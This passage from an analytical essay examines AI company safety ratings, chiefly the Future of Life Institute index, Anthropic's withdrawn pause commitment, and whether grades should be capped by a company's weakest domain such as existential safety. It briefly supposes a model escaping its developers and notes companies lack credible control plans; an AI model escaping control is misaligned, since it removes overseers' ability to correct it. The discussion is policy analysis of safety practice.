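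Anthropic argues that a careful company does more good by competing at the frontier of AI than by staying out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this strategy in October in reply to a critic. He calls it a "race to the top", in which building the technology responsibly at the frontier raises the standard that others have to meet, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

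The ratings give this argument mixed support. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the July index, and Stelling and colleagues note that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call that commitment impractical. But the leading companies have moved away from commitments to pause, and some cite their competitors as the reason.

### Should company ratings have gates?

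The best argument for a gate is that good practices in other domains would do little about a failure of control. Publishing system prompts and protecting whistleblowers are useful, but neither would contain a model that had escaped its developers. Yet when domain scores are averaged, high marks for these practices can offset the lack of a plan for control.

An average grade may also change little when a company withdraws an important promise. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, and its overall grade was a C+ in both. Other changes in those months may have affected the grade. The reviewers' comments show that they didn't ignore the withdrawal, but a reader who followed only the overall grade would have missed it.

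A cap would also suit the index's purpose. The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put companies' reputations at stake and so counterbalance the pressure for profit. A company can currently protect its reputation by improving whichever domain is easiest, but under a cap it would have to work on its weakest domain.

The first difficulty is choosing the gate. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm today's chatbots can do. Someone who agrees might prefer a gate on current harms. If each company's grade for current harms capped its overall grade, Meta would fall from a D+ to a D- and no other grade in the July index would change. The gate on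 existential safety lowers six grades, so the results would largely depend on which harms the rater thinks matter most.

Gates on more specific properties have the same problem. Among the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, seven scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic's described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept. A gate would limit the grades of seven, eleven or all twelve companies, depending on which of these properties it required.

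When every company fails a gate, they all get the bottom grade, and the ratings bunch there as they do in AMSTAR 2. Giving them all an F would be accurate if no company has a credible plan for controlling very powerful AI. But identical grades wouldn't help an engineer decide where to work or a regulator decide whom to inspect first, so both would still need the average score.

The strict cap could also give companies less reason to improve. Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+ between the last two editions, and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework. Under the strict cap, Meta would have an F, and no improvement outside existential safety could raise that grade. Publishing the uncapped score as well would help, though a company may not care much about that score if headlines report its F.

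I think the most serious weakness is the evidence. Under the fourth condition, an assessor must be able to observe a gated property reliably, but the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose. It acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, or verify individual claims. A gate on written commitments would be easier to check, but a company could pass it by publishing a promise that it later withdraws.

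The easiest property to observe is whether a company has published a safety framework, but capping companies without one at D would change no grades. Four of the nine companies have no published framework, and all four already have a D- or an F. A gate on a credible plan for control would matter far more, but the July reviewers would probably have failed all nine companies on it, and outsiders have no agreed way to recognise such a plan if a company produced one.
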